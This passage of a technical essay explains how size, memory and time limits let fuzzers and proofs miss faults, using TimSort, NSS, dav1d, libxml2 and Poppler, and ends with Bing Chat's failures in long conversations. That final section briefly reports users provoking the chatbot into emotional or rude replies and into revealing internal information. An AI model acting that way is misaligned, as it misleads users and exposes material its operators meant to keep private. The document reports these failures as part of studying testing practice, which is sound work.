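The hand proof contained a false claim that two neighbouring runs on the stack could never both break the rule. *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* (Auger, Jugé and colleagues, 2018) gives a sequence of nine runs that leaves runs of length 109, 83, 56, 28 and 27 on the stack. The first is shorter than the next two combined (83 + 56), and so is the second (56 + 28). The paper also gives an input that needs 50 stack entries, one more than Java had.

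Auger and colleagues also calculated a safe stack length for the unrepaired code, but could guarantee only that 86 entries would be enough for any array Java allows. Comments in Java's source code had already rejected Python's 85 entries as too inefficient. Carine Pivoteau, one of the researchers, reported the problem in OpenJDK's *JDK 8203864* and urged the maintainers to repair the rule, as Python's maintainers had already done. This time Java's maintainers did repair it, in Java 11.0.1 and 12.

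The regression test for TimSort shows why large inputs rarely stay in a test suite. Priima set the regular version at 67,108,864 elements and marked two larger ones, which needed 8 GB and 32 GB, as unsuitable for regular use on all platforms. OpenJDK's *JDK 8199265* reports that the regular version still ran out of memory on a machine that allowed it 385 MB, and OpenJDK's *JDK 8220613* records that it frequently timed out. It also could not check whether 49 entries were enough, because sorting its array needs only 41.

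### Limiting steps instead of sizes

Bounded model checking takes much less human work than a proof in KeY. The tester sets a maximum number of loop steps, and the tool copies the loop's body that many times and translates the copies into a logical formula. A solver, often a SAT solver like Alloy's, then searches for an input that makes a check fail. Alloy limits the number of elements, but a model checker can limit the loop steps instead and let the array's length be any value an `int` can hold.

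Two steps are enough to expose the binary search fault. In an array of n elements, the first sum is 0 + (n − 1), which always fits. If the middle element is too small, `low` becomes (n − 1)/2, rounded down, plus 1. The second sum is n plus (n − 1)/2, rounded down, which overflows if n is at least 1,431,655,766. An array of that many integers would take up 5.7 GB, but the model checker only needs to represent its length and the one or two elements that the search reads.

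A higher step limit reveals the fault in shorter arrays. Six steps are enough to reveal it in the array of 1.1 billion bytes from the 2004 report, and 31 are enough for the shortest array that fails. But if a tester caps the array at 1,000 elements, perhaps to make the solver faster, no number of steps will reveal the fault.

The step limit can hide faults, so model checkers can add an unwinding assertion, which checks that the loop has finished after the last copy of its body. The assertion fails if any permitted input would keep the loop going, which means the limit was too low. For the corrected binary search, the assertion fails with a limit of 30 steps, because an array of 2^30 elements can need 31, but holds with a limit of 31, because no Java array needs more. If the other checks also pass at that limit, they hold for every array Java allows.

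For binary search, 31 is therefore a completeness threshold, which means that if no failure occurs within that limit, none can occur beyond it. Other programs may have a threshold too, but it can be hard to find or too large to use. For a system with a finite number of states, one safe threshold is the number of steps needed to get to the reachable state farthest from the start, taking the shortest route. Computing that number can be as hard as checking the system itself, and a program with only 100 bits of memory can have up to 2^100 states.

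The 16-bit newline counter from earlier is a harder case for this method. Its loop runs once for each byte, so the overflow needs at least 65,536 iterations, and a model checker limited to 1,000 would not find it. The unwinding assertion would fail, though, because longer files keep the loop running past that limit, so the tester would at least know that the clean result was incomplete. LibFuzzer can print its length limit when it starts, but it doesn't check whether longer files would matter.

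TimSort's crash is also a poor target, because the code has to loop over 67 million elements before it crashes. A tester could instead isolate the merging code, represent the run lengths as symbols and check the rule after each merge. Five runs would then be enough to find the fault.

### What a proof takes for granted

A proof or a model check can cover every size and still miss a fault if its specification is wrong or its arithmetic differs from the computer's. Bentley's proof has the second problem. As Bloch notes, Bentley described the faulty line as giving the average of the two positions, rounded down to a whole number. That is true of mathematical integers, which have no maximum, and the proof is sound for them at any array length, but the description is false for 32-bit integers.

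As Meyer notes, Bentley called his proof "still unfinished by some standards" and asked how one would prove that the program was free of errors such as word overflow. A model checker that represented the numbers as mathematical integers would also have approved the faulty line, however many steps it checked. The TimSort team avoided this problem by extending KeY to support Java's integer arithmetic, including overflow, and using that arithmetic in their proof.

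A specification can also be too weak. If it requires only that a sorting program produce an array in ascending order, a program that replaces every element with zero satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same elements as the input.

Bloch concludes that programmers must test a program even if they have proved it correct. But more testing would have made little difference for Bentley's binary search in the 1980s, because he could not have tested an array large enough to trigger the fault.

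## NSS and dav1d: two fuzzers with size limits

Unlike Bentley, the developers of NSS and dav1d could have run a test that exposed the fault in their code. Browsers and many other programs use these two open-source libraries to process data from the internet, and OSS-Fuzz had tested both for years. In each library, a security researcher found a serious fault that the fuzzers had missed, and each researcher blamed the miss partly on a size limit. The limit explains the miss in dav1d but little of the miss in NSS.

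### A signature too long for its buffer

NSS (Network Security Services), Mozilla's cryptography library, checks digital signatures, such as the one on the certificate that a website presents to prove its identity. Tavis Ormandy (2021), of Google's security team Project Zero, found that NSS reserved 2,048 bytes for a signature and copied the signature in without checking that it would fit. A longer signature overwrote whatever came next in memory, which could let an attacker take control of the program. Mozilla (2021) rated the fault critical. It threatened programs that use NSS to verify signatures, such as e-mail clients and PDF viewers, but not Firefox, which checks certificates with a separate library.

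The original code dates from October 2003. It became exploitable in June 2012, when developers reorganised it, and in 2017 they repeated the mistake while adding support for RSA-PSS signatures.

NSS was one of the first projects in OSS-Fuzz. Mozilla also ran its own fuzzers, with a carefully chosen set of inputs and custom code for changing them, and built NSS every night with a tool that detects memory errors. Coverity, which checks source code for mistakes without running it, had monitored NSS since at least 2008. Google tested NSS separately until 2015, while Chrome still used it.

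NSS copied the signature into a buffer before checking whether it was valid, so even a few kilobytes of the letter A could cause an overflow. Memory-error detectors easily catch this kind of overflow. Mozilla's tests already executed the faulty code, its corpus contained relevant inputs, and its custom code could lengthen the right parts of them.

### Separate fuzzers, one coverage figure

Ormandy gives three explanations for the miss. Mozilla tested the components of NSS separately, it limited inputs to 10,000 bytes, and OSS-Fuzz combined the coverage of all the NSS fuzzers into one figure.

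NSS checks a certificate by decoding its bytes into objects, such as a public key, and then using those objects to verify the signature. A fuzzer called QuickDER gave the decoder a wide variety of data and might have produced a key that could trigger the overflow, but it threw away the decoded objects without using them to verify a signature. Another fuzzer tested the server side of TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. It ran code involved in verifying certificates, but only with certificates that the developers had written into the harness.

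| Fuzzer | Varies the certificate | Runs verification code |
|---|---|---|
| QuickDER | yes | no |
| TLS server | no | yes |

A fuzzer has to run both the decoder and the signature verification code to find the fault. The combined coverage figure didn't show that no single fuzzer did both. Suppose the decoder and the verification code have 500 lines each, and one fuzzer runs every line of the decoder while another runs every line of the verification code. The combined coverage is 100%, although neither fuzzer has verified the signature on a certificate it has changed.

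Ormandy recommends a separate coverage figure for each fuzzer. This would have shown that the QuickDER fuzzer never reached the verification code. But the TLS server fuzzer's figure would still have shown that code as covered, and someone would have had to read the harness to learn that the certificates never changed.

Coverage can also lead a fuzzer to discard the input it needs. Ormandy gives the example of a command called foo, which writes as many bytes as the user requests into a 128-byte buffer and so can overflow it. A second command, bar, calls the same function but always requests exactly 128 bytes. Running bar executes all of foo's code and a little more. A fuzzer that trims its corpus to the fewest inputs with the same coverage will therefore keep bar and drop foo, even though only foo can cause the overflow.

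Ormandy's own fuzzer avoided this by recording the chain of function calls that led to each piece of code, so it would have kept both commands. It also cut certificates into their components and recombined them. This fuzzer found the NSS fault, but Ormandy isn't sure that the discovery validates these ideas, and he sees no reason why much simpler fuzzing couldn't have found the fault earlier.

### A certificate that fits under the limit

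To demonstrate the fault, Ormandy generates a 16,608-bit RSA-PSS key, which is 224 bits more than the buffer can hold, and uses it to sign its own certificate. The key and the signature are each 2,076 bytes long, and the certificate contains both, which makes 4,152 bytes. The name, dates and other fields probably add a few hundred more, so the whole certificate should take up less than 5,000 bytes, or half the limit.

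Even shorter certificates would trigger the fault. Mozilla's public disclosure, *CVE-2021-43527* (Dennis Jackson, 2021), puts the threshold at signatures larger than 16,384 bits, so 2,049 bytes are enough. If the other fields take up 500 bytes, a 10,000-byte limit leaves room for a key and signature of 2,049 to 4,750 bytes each.

The limit alone therefore cannot explain why QuickDER missed the fault. Without the limit, QuickDER would still have thrown away every key it decoded. It could have found the fault within the limit if Mozilla had made it verify signatures. Some other NSS fuzzers already had higher limits. In the NSS release that fixed the fault, the TLS client fuzzer had a limit of 20,000 bytes, according to Nest's *tls-client-no_fuzzer_mode.options*, a copy of its settings file.

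A fuzzer that did verify signatures might still have taken a long time to find the fault. NSS rejects an RSA-PSS signature unless it is exactly as long as the key. Starting from a certificate with a common 256-byte key, the fuzzer would have to make both the key and the signature eight times as long and keep their lengths equal. As with the padding in GitHub's web-server example, coverage would not show whether it was getting closer. Raising the size limit would not have made the lengths easier to match.

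A lower size limit could have prevented a fuzzer from finding the fault, at least with self-signed certificates. The shortest key and signature that cause the overflow add up to 4,098 bytes, two more than libFuzzer's default limit. BoringSSL, which Chrome now uses instead of NSS, has a settings file called *cert.options* that limits its certificate fuzzer to 3,072 bytes. If BoringSSL had contained the same fault, that fuzzer could not have found it with a self-signed RSA-PSS certificate.

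Ormandy still recommends raising the NSS limit, to 2^24 − 1 bytes (about 17 MB). This is the size of the largest certificate that a server can present when it sets up a TLS connection. NSS may accept larger objects, but an attacker could not deliver them through TLS, so any fault that needs one would be less serious.

Basing the limit on what an attacker can send makes more sense than choosing a round number, but TLS is only one way for a signature to reach NSS, and the TLS maximum doesn't limit the size of a signature in an e-mail. Jackson thought programs that handle signed e-mail and certain signed files were likely to be affected, while programs that use NSS for TLS might be, depending on their configuration.

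### Changes to the NSS fuzzers

Mozilla fixed the fault in NSS before it became public on 1 December 2021. The fix, in *Bug 1737470*, makes NSS check that a signature is within the size limits.

The fuzzers' limits took longer to change. Mozilla adjusted them in July 2024 in the settings files for QuickDER and the TLS fuzzers, but a separate script that scheduled Mozilla's own automatic fuzzing runs still gave QuickDER a limit of 10,000 bytes. The settings files therefore didn't show the limit those runs used. An update by Schanck (2024), in *Bug 1921490*, removed that limit from the script in September 2024, nearly three years after the disclosure, and made the runs take their limits from the settings files.

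Raising the limits also exposed a fault in the fuzzing code. In *NSS TLS client fuzzer crashes in TlsMutators::ShuffleRecords*, mdauer reports that the code for changing inputs first copied each input to the stack, a small area of memory for temporary data. Under the new limits, some inputs were too large for the stack and crashed the fuzzer.

Under Mozilla's current guide, *Fuzzing NSS*, developers should set a maximum input length of 16,777,215 bytes for every new fuzzer, the same number Ormandy proposed. They should also let input length grow gradually, but each of Mozilla's automatic runs lasted only five minutes under the 2024 script, so a run might never get close to 17 MB.

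Mozilla has also begun testing more of the process from start to finish. The 2024 update added a fuzzer for PKCS #12, a file format that stores certificates together with their private keys. The fuzzer decodes a file, verifies it, and then imports the certificate and key, stopping if any step fails. It has the new 17 MB size limit and a memory limit of 4,096 MB, twice libFuzzer's default.

Testing the whole process is harder than testing the decoder alone. Almost any random change to a signed file makes its signature invalid, so NSS rejects the file before reaching the later steps. Mozilla gets round this with a build called "Totally Lacking Security", which replaces some cryptographic checks with dummies.

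More recently, Mozilla's *NSS 3.122 release notes* list better coverage reports and an automatic check that fails if new code isn't tested. If "tested" means that some test runs the code, the check would not have caught this fault, because Mozilla's tests already ran the faulty lines.

### A frame with two billion pixels

Dav1d decodes video in the AV1 format, which most web browsers support. In late 2023, Nick Galloway, a Google security engineer working part-time with Project Zero, found an integer overflow in the decoder that could make it write outside its reserved memory.

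AV1 can divide each frame of a video into rectangular tiles. When dav1d decodes a video with several threads (parts of a program that run at the same time), it calculates an offset for each tile to find where the tile's data begins in memory. It stored these offsets as signed 32-bit integers, which can overflow, as one did in Java's binary search. With only one thread, dav1d uses an offset of zero, so the fault has no effect.

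Gramner (2023) notes in the repair, *Fix tile_start_off calculations for extremely large frame sizes*, that the offset is a number of pixels. In a frame 50,000 pixels wide and 50,000 high, a tile that starts 45,000 rows down has an offset of 45,000 × 50,000, or 2.25 billion, ignoring some padding. This is too large for the integer, so dav1d stores 2,250,000,000 − 2^32 = −2,044,967,296. It then uses this number to calculate where to write.

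The fuzzing harness limited frames to 4096 × 4096 pixels, or 2^24. An offset overflows at 2^31, so a frame would have to be about 128 times larger than the harness allowed. By coincidence, Ormandy proposed almost exactly the same number of bytes for NSS, which was ample for the fault there.

The limit applied only in the harness, so the fuzzer tested dav1d with a restriction that many users did not have. On 64-bit systems, dav1d had no limit unless the program using it set one. On 32-bit systems, dav1d itself refuses frames larger than 8192 × 8192 pixels, and frames within that limit are too small to trigger the overflow.

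Galloway removed the limit and ran the fuzzer's existing four-thread version with UBSan, a compiler feature that reports errors such as integer overflow as they happen. This run exposed the fault.

The dav1d experiment is much better evidence about the effect of a limit than the NSS case. Galloway could expose the fault with the existing harness by removing one restriction, whereas Ormandy used a new fuzzer that differed from Mozilla's in several ways, so his discovery doesn't show which difference mattered. The dav1d harness also rejected every frame that could cause the overflow, so running the fuzzer for longer would not have helped. The NSS limit didn't rule out the fault, because a certificate that triggered it could fit in half the space allowed.

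The relevant size in dav1d is the number of pixels, which depends little on file length. A video states its frame dimensions in a header, so a short file can specify an enormous frame. LibFuzzer's byte limit would have been a poor guide to which frames the fuzzer could try.

Galloway then let the fuzzer vary ten of dav1d's settings, including the frame size limit. The original harness used either one thread or four, so it would miss a fault that appeared only with three or 19. It also never turned on the setting that outputs invisible frames. Galloway reports no further vulnerabilities from the other approaches he tried, including fuzzing on ARM processors, where dav1d runs different code that OSS-Fuzz had not tested.

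### How a memory limit became a size limit

The harness had a frame limit because large frames need a lot of memory. Even at one byte per pixel, a frame of 2^31 pixels takes 2.1 GB. Colour information commonly adds half as much again, bringing the total to 3.2 GB, and the decoder needs more memory on top of that. OSS-Fuzz allows each fuzzer 2.5 GB, according to Galloway. Even without the frame limit, the fuzzer would therefore probably have run out of memory on OSS-Fuzz's own machines before decoding a frame that large.

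Janne Grunau (2018) added the limit to *dav1d_fuzzer.c* in October to stop the fuzzer from running out of memory or exceeding OSS-Fuzz's 25-second time limit. These failures were a nuisance because developers had to look at a report for each one, and the report usually showed only that a large frame needs a lot of memory.

One of these reports came fairly close to the size that triggers the overflow. *Add an option to limit the maximum decode frame size*, from VideoLAN, the organisation behind dav1d, describes how Chromium's fuzzer ran out of memory on a frame of 48,000 × 32,256 pixels. That is 1.55 billion pixels, 72% of the number needed. The fuzzer was running on a 32-bit system, which could not have held a much larger frame. The report is a request for an optional size limit in dav1d, partly to protect programs from running out of memory and partly to spare fuzzers from false alarms.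 Gramner (2019) added the option in *lib.c* in May of that year.

The developers then used that option in the harness. They had reason to expect more thorough tests, because the new limit applied to the total number of pixels instead of to width and height separately. VideoLAN's *dav1d_fuzzer* gives 65535 × 192 as an example of a strange frame shape the fuzzer could now try. This is a sensible way to look for faults that depend on a frame's width or height alone, but it can't find a fault that depends on their product.

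Once the harness rejects large frames before decoding them, the fuzzer produces no more out-of-memory reports like Chromium's, so developers lose the reminder that large frames remain untested. The fuzzer's results look cleaner, but dav1d is no safer on those frames than before.

Other video decoders have the same problem. The libvpx fuzzer, for example, also comes with build settings that cap frame size and memory.

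### Limits in the product and tests with more memory

Galloway argues that such limits belong in the product rather than the fuzzer. If dav1d had refused all frames above 4096 × 4096 pixels, the fault could not have harmed anyone, and the harness would have tested every frame size that dav1d accepts. But some users legitimately need larger pictures. A 16,000 × 9,000 panorama, for example, has 144 million pixels, almost nine times the harness limit.

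Developers who use dav1d in their own programs can choose their own limit, since they know better what their users need. *Limit max frame size in DAV1D decoder* set one for WebRTC, which browsers use for video calls. A product's limit can help even if it is higher than the fuzzer's. A limit of 8192 × 8192 pixels, which 32-bit systems already had, would prevent the overflow, although the fuzzer would leave three-quarters of the permitted range of frame sizes untested.

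For products that have to accept large inputs, Galloway suggests running some fuzzers with much more memory than usual. This reduces ordinary testing, because a 64 GB machine can run 25 fuzzers at 2.5 GB each but only four at 16 GB each. If testers used the larger setting for one hour a day, they would lose about 4% of their ordinary fuzzing time and get four fuzzer-hours a day on frames they would otherwise never test.

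That seems a good trade-off for a decoder as widely used as dav1d, though it depends on how quickly the fuzzer generates large frames. Testers could speed this up by adding a few to the corpus. They would also need to raise the time limit, since a frame of two billion pixels takes much longer to decode than one of 16 million.

The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for AI systems that find and repair security faults, later reused the dav1d fault to see whether the competing systems would find it. David Wank's *CVE 2024 1580* gives the name of their harness as "dav1d_fuzzer_mt@NO_OOM". OOM means "out of memory", so the organisers had presumably turned off the reports that led dav1d's developers to limit the frame size.

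Gramner's fix, released in dav1d 1.4.0, corrected the offset calculation, so very large frames no longer cause this overflow. But in April 2026, a copy of Grunau's standard harness in Firefox's source code still had the limit of 4096 × 4096 pixels. A fuzzer that uses it would miss any other fault that needs a larger frame.

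## libxml2 and Poppler: faults that need gigabytes of input or hours of running

Galloway exposed the dav1d fault by removing one restriction from an existing harness. Other faults need so much more input or running time than the usual limits allow that no project could practically lift those limits for more than a few runs. GitHub gives two examples from software that OSS-Fuzz had tested for years. A fault in the XML library libxml2 needs more than 2 GB of input, and one in the PDF library Poppler took 12 hours to trigger.

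### A name two gigabytes long

XML is a text format that uses names to label the parts of a document. When libxml2 reads a long name, it adds up the length as it goes and then uses the total to find where the name began. Shortened, the code is:

```c
int len = 0;
/* read the name, adding each character's length to len */
return xmlDictLookup(ctxt->dict, ctxt->input->cur - len, len);
```

At this point `cur` marks the end of the name, so subtracting `len` should give the start. But `len` is a signed 32-bit integer, and a name of 2^31 bytes makes it overflow to −2^31. Subtracting a negative number moves forwards, so libxml2 tries to read the name from 2 GB past its end. The crash log in *Integer overflow in xmlParseNameComplex*, the original libxml2 bug report, shows two addresses exactly 2^31 bytes apart. The report puts the threshold at 2^32 characters, but its demonstration needs only half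 that many. According to *CVE-2022-40303 Detail* in NVD, the US government's database of security faults, several counters in libxml2 can overflow on such documents, and the program typically crashes.

A name of this length takes up 2,048 MB, counting a megabyte as 2^20 bytes. That alone would use up libFuzzer's default memory limit.

The demonstration also needs the XML_PARSE_HUGE option, which turns off the parser's size limits. Maddie Stone, who reported the fault while working with Google's Project Zero, called the option "very brittle in general" because libxml2 uses signed 32-bit integers for sizes throughout its code. She expected fuzzers to miss such faults. Some programs use the option, including the security library xmlsec, which turns it on by default.

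libxml2's own fuzzer had limits on both the size and the option. In June 2020, Wellnhofer (2020), in *Add options file for xml fuzzer*, capped inputs at 80,000 bytes in the hope of avoiding timeouts. Some of these came from entities, which are short names that the parser replaces with longer text. If one entity stands for ten copies of a second, the second for ten copies of a third, and so on, nine levels turn a short file into a billion copies of the last piece of text.

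That December, Wellnhofer's *Enforce maximum length of fuzz input* (2020) raised the cap on input length to 500,000 bytes, but lowered it to 50,000 when the parser expands entities. The harness had always turned XML_PARSE_HUGE off, again because of timeouts, and the same change allowed the fuzzer to turn it on. Even so, the longest input allowed was about 4,300 times too short to trigger this crash. Chromium's *libxml xml read memory fuzzer* (2015) turned the option off to avoid running out of stack memory, so raising its size limit would not have exposed the crash.

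*Fix integer overflows with XML_PARSE_HUGE* (Wellnhofer, 2022) repaired the fault by adding limits of 10 million bytes for a name and 1 billion for other content, which apply even when the option is on. Galloway likewise proposed a limit in the product for dav1d. libxml2 still accepts names 20 times as long as the largest input in the 2020 harness, but no permitted name is long enough to overflow the counter.

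### Four billion references in a 3 KB file

Poppler displays PDF files on Ubuntu and many other Linux systems. It manages memory by reference counting, which means each object has a counter for the number of places in the program that refer to it. The program adds one when it stores a new reference and subtracts one when it discards a reference. When the counter reaches zero, no part of the program should still refer to the object, so the program deletes it and frees its memory.

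Poppler tracks the number of references to an object with a 32-bit counter, which returns to its starting value after 2^32 increments. The program can then delete the object while billions of references still point to it. If the program later uses one of those references, it reads or changes whatever now occupies that memory. This is a use-after-free error, and an attacker who controls the new contents may be able to take over the program.

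Backhouse (2025) demonstrated this in *GHSL-2025-054* with annotations, the links and comments attached to a PDF page. The file contains a compressed list of 2^24 (about 16.8 million) references to one annotation, and 256 pages use the list, which raises the annotation's counter 2^24 × 2^8 = 2^32 times.

The file is only 3.1 KB, within libFuzzer's default limit of 4,096 bytes, but twelve hours is 36 times libFuzzer's default time limit of 20 minutes and more than 1,700 times the 25 seconds that OSS-Fuzz allowed dav1d. Even if a fuzzer had produced this file, it would have stopped early and reported a timeout. GitHub notes that timeouts are often false alarms but recommends inspecting them, because some come from real performance faults. A developer who inspected this one might well have concluded that the PDF was just slow to process.

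The running time also makes the Poppler fault less dangerous. Backhouse had not announced it on the open-source security mailing list, and when someone else did, he replied that it takes too long to trigger to be realistically exploitable (*Re*, Backhouse, 2025). Few people would leave a document loading for 12 hours. The libxml2 fault needs much less time, since a parser that reads 100 MB a second would get through the whole 2 GB name in about 21 seconds.

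Poppler's developers fixed the fault in June 2025, two months after Backhouse reported it, by limiting the number of annotations.

### Reducing the capacity instead of enlarging the input

Both faults appear when the program exceeds the largest number a counter can hold. Testers can't easily supply a larger input or run the program for longer, but they can build a version with a smaller limit. For example, if a program mishandles a full buffer that holds 10,000 items, a tester can reduce the buffer to ten items and fill it almost immediately.

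For Poppler, this means using a narrower counter. Backhouse's demonstration incremented the counter 2^32 times in 12 hours, or about 100,000 times a second. The table shows how long counters of different widths would take to wrap at that rate.

| Counter width | Increments before it wraps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 256 | 2.6 milliseconds |
| 16 bits | 65,536 | 0.66 seconds |
| 32 bits | about 4.3 billion | 12 hours |
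| 64 bits | about 1.8 × 10^19 | 5.9 million years |

These times are calculated, not measured, and assume that the increments took up all 12 hours. Poppler also had to start, decompress the list and process the pages, so the increments must have been faster, but a real test would add some fixed overhead. Still, an 8-bit counter should bring the fault within the 1 to 10 milliseconds that fuzzers usually spend on an input. A much simpler file would also be enough to trigger it, such as one with 16 pages that each refer to the same annotation 16 times.

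Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used this method to test a spacecraft file system, which stores data in flash memory until the craft can send it to Earth. Unexpected behaviour in an earlier flash file system had left a Mars rover dangerously low on power. In *Randomized Differential Testing as a Prelude to Formal Verification*, Groce, Holzmann and Joshi describe running random operations on simulated hardware, injecting faults such as sudden resets, and comparing the results with those of an ordinary file system.

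The flight hardware had 2,048 blocks of 32 pages, for a total of 65,536 pages of 4 kB each. The test version typically had six blocks of four pages, for a total of 24 pages of 200 bytes each.

Random tests are slow to fill storage because they delete data as well as write it. Suppose each operation fills or frees one page with equal probability. Starting from empty, it takes about n² operations on average to fill n pages. The small device would fill after about 576 operations, but the flight-sized one would need 4.3 billion, more than the 3.5 billion in the team's longest run without a failure. A real spacecraft could fill its storage much sooner, since it may record data for a long time before deleting any.

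The tests found over 100 faults that damaged the file system or stopped it from working, including some that lost all its contents. Groce and colleagues thought the laboratory's usual tests on real hardware would have been very unlikely to find them. They report that larger configurations were less effective at exposing errors that need an unusual combination of conditions, but they don't measure how many of the faults depended on the small device.

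Testers can also simulate running out of memory. The harness makes one memory request fail and checks how the program handles it, so the test doesn't have to use up all the memory. In libxml2's *Inject random malloc failures when fuzzing*, a developer guessed that this would reveal at least 50 to 100 faults. They were not critical, because an attacker usually can't control when memory runs out. In a recent harness, Debian's *xml.c*, the test input determines when the failure happens, so the fuzzer can try failures at different points.

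libxml2 also has a special setting for arrays. They normally start with room for several elements and grow by half when they fill up. In fuzzing builds they start with room for only one, so the code that enlarges them runs at the second element. This makes faults in ordinary growth easier to find, but the maximum size of an array stays at up to a billion elements, which the fuzzer will never reach.

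### When a smaller capacity misleads

Some capacities are not set in one place. For example, a compiler keeps values in a processor's registers, a small set of very fast storage locations, and moves some to memory when the registers run out. Faults in the code that does this are hard to find on processors with many registers, but the number of registers affects much of the compiler's design. LLVM's compiler has an option that limits it to eight registers of each kind. One of its developers could not recall finding any bugs in the register code this way, probably because x86 processors are common and have few registers, so compiling for them already tests that code well. He expected a limit of three registers to reveal some bugs, but also to cause too many failures that were not bugs, because other parts of the system need more than three.

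Other programs need a minimum capacity to work. A program whose tasks wait for one another may stop forever if it can run only two at a time. Groce and colleagues found that some commercial file systems will not run on unrealistically small devices. The team designed its own file system to work on tiny hardware from the start, which is much easier than changing a finished program. Even then, a device that was too small ran out of space after a few operations, before anything interesting could happen.

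With Poppler's counters, the main difficulty would be false alarms. An 8-bit counter would wrap on any document that refers to one object 256 times, which a long, ordinary PDF might do. A crash in the test version shows that nothing stops the counter from wrapping at 256, but someone still has to work out whether anything in the real program would stop it before 2^32. After the repair, the cap on annotations might stop it, but the test version would keep crashing unless the developers lowered the cap along with the counter's size.

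The tester also has to know which capacity to reduce. In libxml2, making `len` a 16-bit integer would let a name of 32,768 bytes overflow it, which is well within the fuzzer's 500,000-byte limit. But a tester who picked out that variable would already have suspected the fault. The method is more useful when the candidates are easy to list, as in Poppler, where Backhouse found the same type of counter in only four places. Some testers make all their program's limits adjustable and let the fuzzer choose them at random, so they don't have to guess which one matters.

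Testing only a small version of a device can also miss faults, because some may occur only on a large one. Groce and colleagues accepted this risk for reasons similar to those behind the small scope hypothesis, but they also tested realistic configurations.

### Rewarding the fuzzer for new values

With value coverage, a fuzzer counts each new range of a variable's values as new code, so it keeps an input that raises a counter into a new range. This can greatly increase the number of inputs to keep, so GitHub recommends value coverage only for variables that the input controls and that affect critical operations. Choosing these variables takes experience.

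The choice of ranges matters too. If a tester divides the values of a 32-bit counter into 256 equal ranges, each covers 16.8 million values, and the fuzzer records no progress when the counter rises from ten to ten million. With ranges that double in width, such as 1, 2–3, 4–7 and 8–15, it would record progress much earlier.

This helps the fuzzer search, but each input still takes as long to run as before. At 100,000 increments a second, Poppler's counter reaches about 2.5 million in 25 seconds. That is just past 2^21, so it would need another 11 doublings to wrap, each doubling the running time.

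The same applies to libxml2. Value coverage could reward ever longer names, but the fuzzer would still have to store and parse them. At 100 MB a second, it could test about 4,000 two-gigabyte names a day, compared with 86 million small inputs at 1,000 a second. Keeping 500 of these names in the corpus would take about a terabyte. Value coverage works better combined with a smaller capacity. With an 8-bit counter, the fuzzer could reach 256 in eight doublings and run every input in milliseconds.

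### Finding the fault in the code

GitHub knows of no effective fuzzing strategy for faults as extreme as these and recommends static analysis, concolic testing and manual review instead.

Static analysis examines the code without running it, so a fault that needs 2 GB of input takes no more work to find than one that needs two bytes. A tool could list every 32-bit integer that grows inside a loop whose length depends on the input. The list for libxml2 would be long, and many entries would probably be harmless because some other limit stops the loop first. A developer would have to check each one.

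Concolic testing runs the program on a real input and records, as logical formulas, the conditions that made it take each branch. A solver then looks for an input that would take a different branch. This suits the web-server fault described earlier, where the solver only has to find the padding that makes a divisor zero. libxml2's counter is harder because it rises only a little with each character, so a tool that follows the loop step by step would need up to two billion steps to reach the overflow. Bounded model checking has the same difficulty with the 16-bit newline counter, on a much smaller scale.

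A human reviewer can spot the fault without running the two billion steps, by noticing that `len` is a 32-bit integer and that nothing limits the name's length. Experience with similar faults helps. Stone compared the one she found to CVE-2022-29824, an earlier fault in the same library. Once reviewers suspect a fault, they need only one run to confirm it. Stone created her 2 GB document with a single line of Python, and Backhouse could wait 12 hours for a result, during which a fuzzer running 1,000 tests a second would try 43 million inputs.

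Developers can also make review easier by putting risky calculations in one place. The libxml2 developers recently added a shared function for enlarging arrays that checks for overflow, and began using it in several parts of the library, according to the change history in Fuchsia, a Google operating system that keeps a copy of libxml2. Reviewers can check that function once instead of checking every copy of the calculation.

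## Bing Chat and ChatGPT: failures in long conversations

A reviewer could find the libxml2 fault by reading the code, but nobody can yet predict from a language model's parameters how it will behave after 50 turns. To find out, someone has to hold a conversation that long. Microsoft publicly described Bing Chat's failures in long conversations in 2023, and OpenAI described ChatGPT's in 2025, in both cases only after members of the public had run into them.

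### Bing Chat's first week

Microsoft opened a limited preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine in early February 2023. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of use, said that in sessions of 15 or more questions Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. A few sessions had lasted two hours. According to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023), researchers and journalists had got the chatbot to become "emotional", reveal internal information or get confused. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* adds that it sometimes went off topic or was rude.

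Microsoft wrote that it could not develop a product like Bing Chat "solely in the lab". It "didn't fully envision" people using the chat for entertainment and to explore the world in general. It also thought most users would never see the odd replies, because provoking them took a lot of prompting.

The post doesn't give the length of Microsoft's test conversations before the launch, so it is unclear whether testers had a turn limit. They could have missed the problem even without one, because a tester who imitates someone looking for a fact will usually stop once Bing has given it. A thousand such tests might include very few with 15 questions.

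### A cap of five turns

On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day. It announced this in a second post titled *The new Bing & Edge*. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the earlier conversation from the model's input.

The cap did not last long in that form. Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023), Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023), Digital Trends (2023) and Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) record most of the increases:

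| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| A few days later | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 4 March | 8 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| By 31 March | 20 | 200 |

The five-turn limit was built into the product itself, which is the remedy Galloway proposed for dav1d. It was well below the 15 turns at which Microsoft had reported trouble. Microsoft said the vast majority of people found their answers within five turns, so most of its user feedback presumably came from sessions that short.

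The cap affected more than the roughly 1% of conversations that had 50 or more messages. Fifty messages is about 25 turns if Microsoft counted questions and replies separately, so the cap also cut off every conversation of six to 24 turns. Microsoft didn't say how many of those there were. The cap most affected people who had found a use for long chats, and they complained. When Microsoft raised the cap to six turns, it acknowledged the complaints and said it intended to bring longer chats back.

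A cap on turns also limits only roughly how much the model has to read. A user can paste a long document into one question, and Microsoft was planning to give the model four times as much search data for some factual queries. With dav1d, too, the length of a file was a poor guide to the size of its frames. The daily cap limited how long people could spend with the chatbot, but it did even less to prevent confusion because the model started each session afresh.

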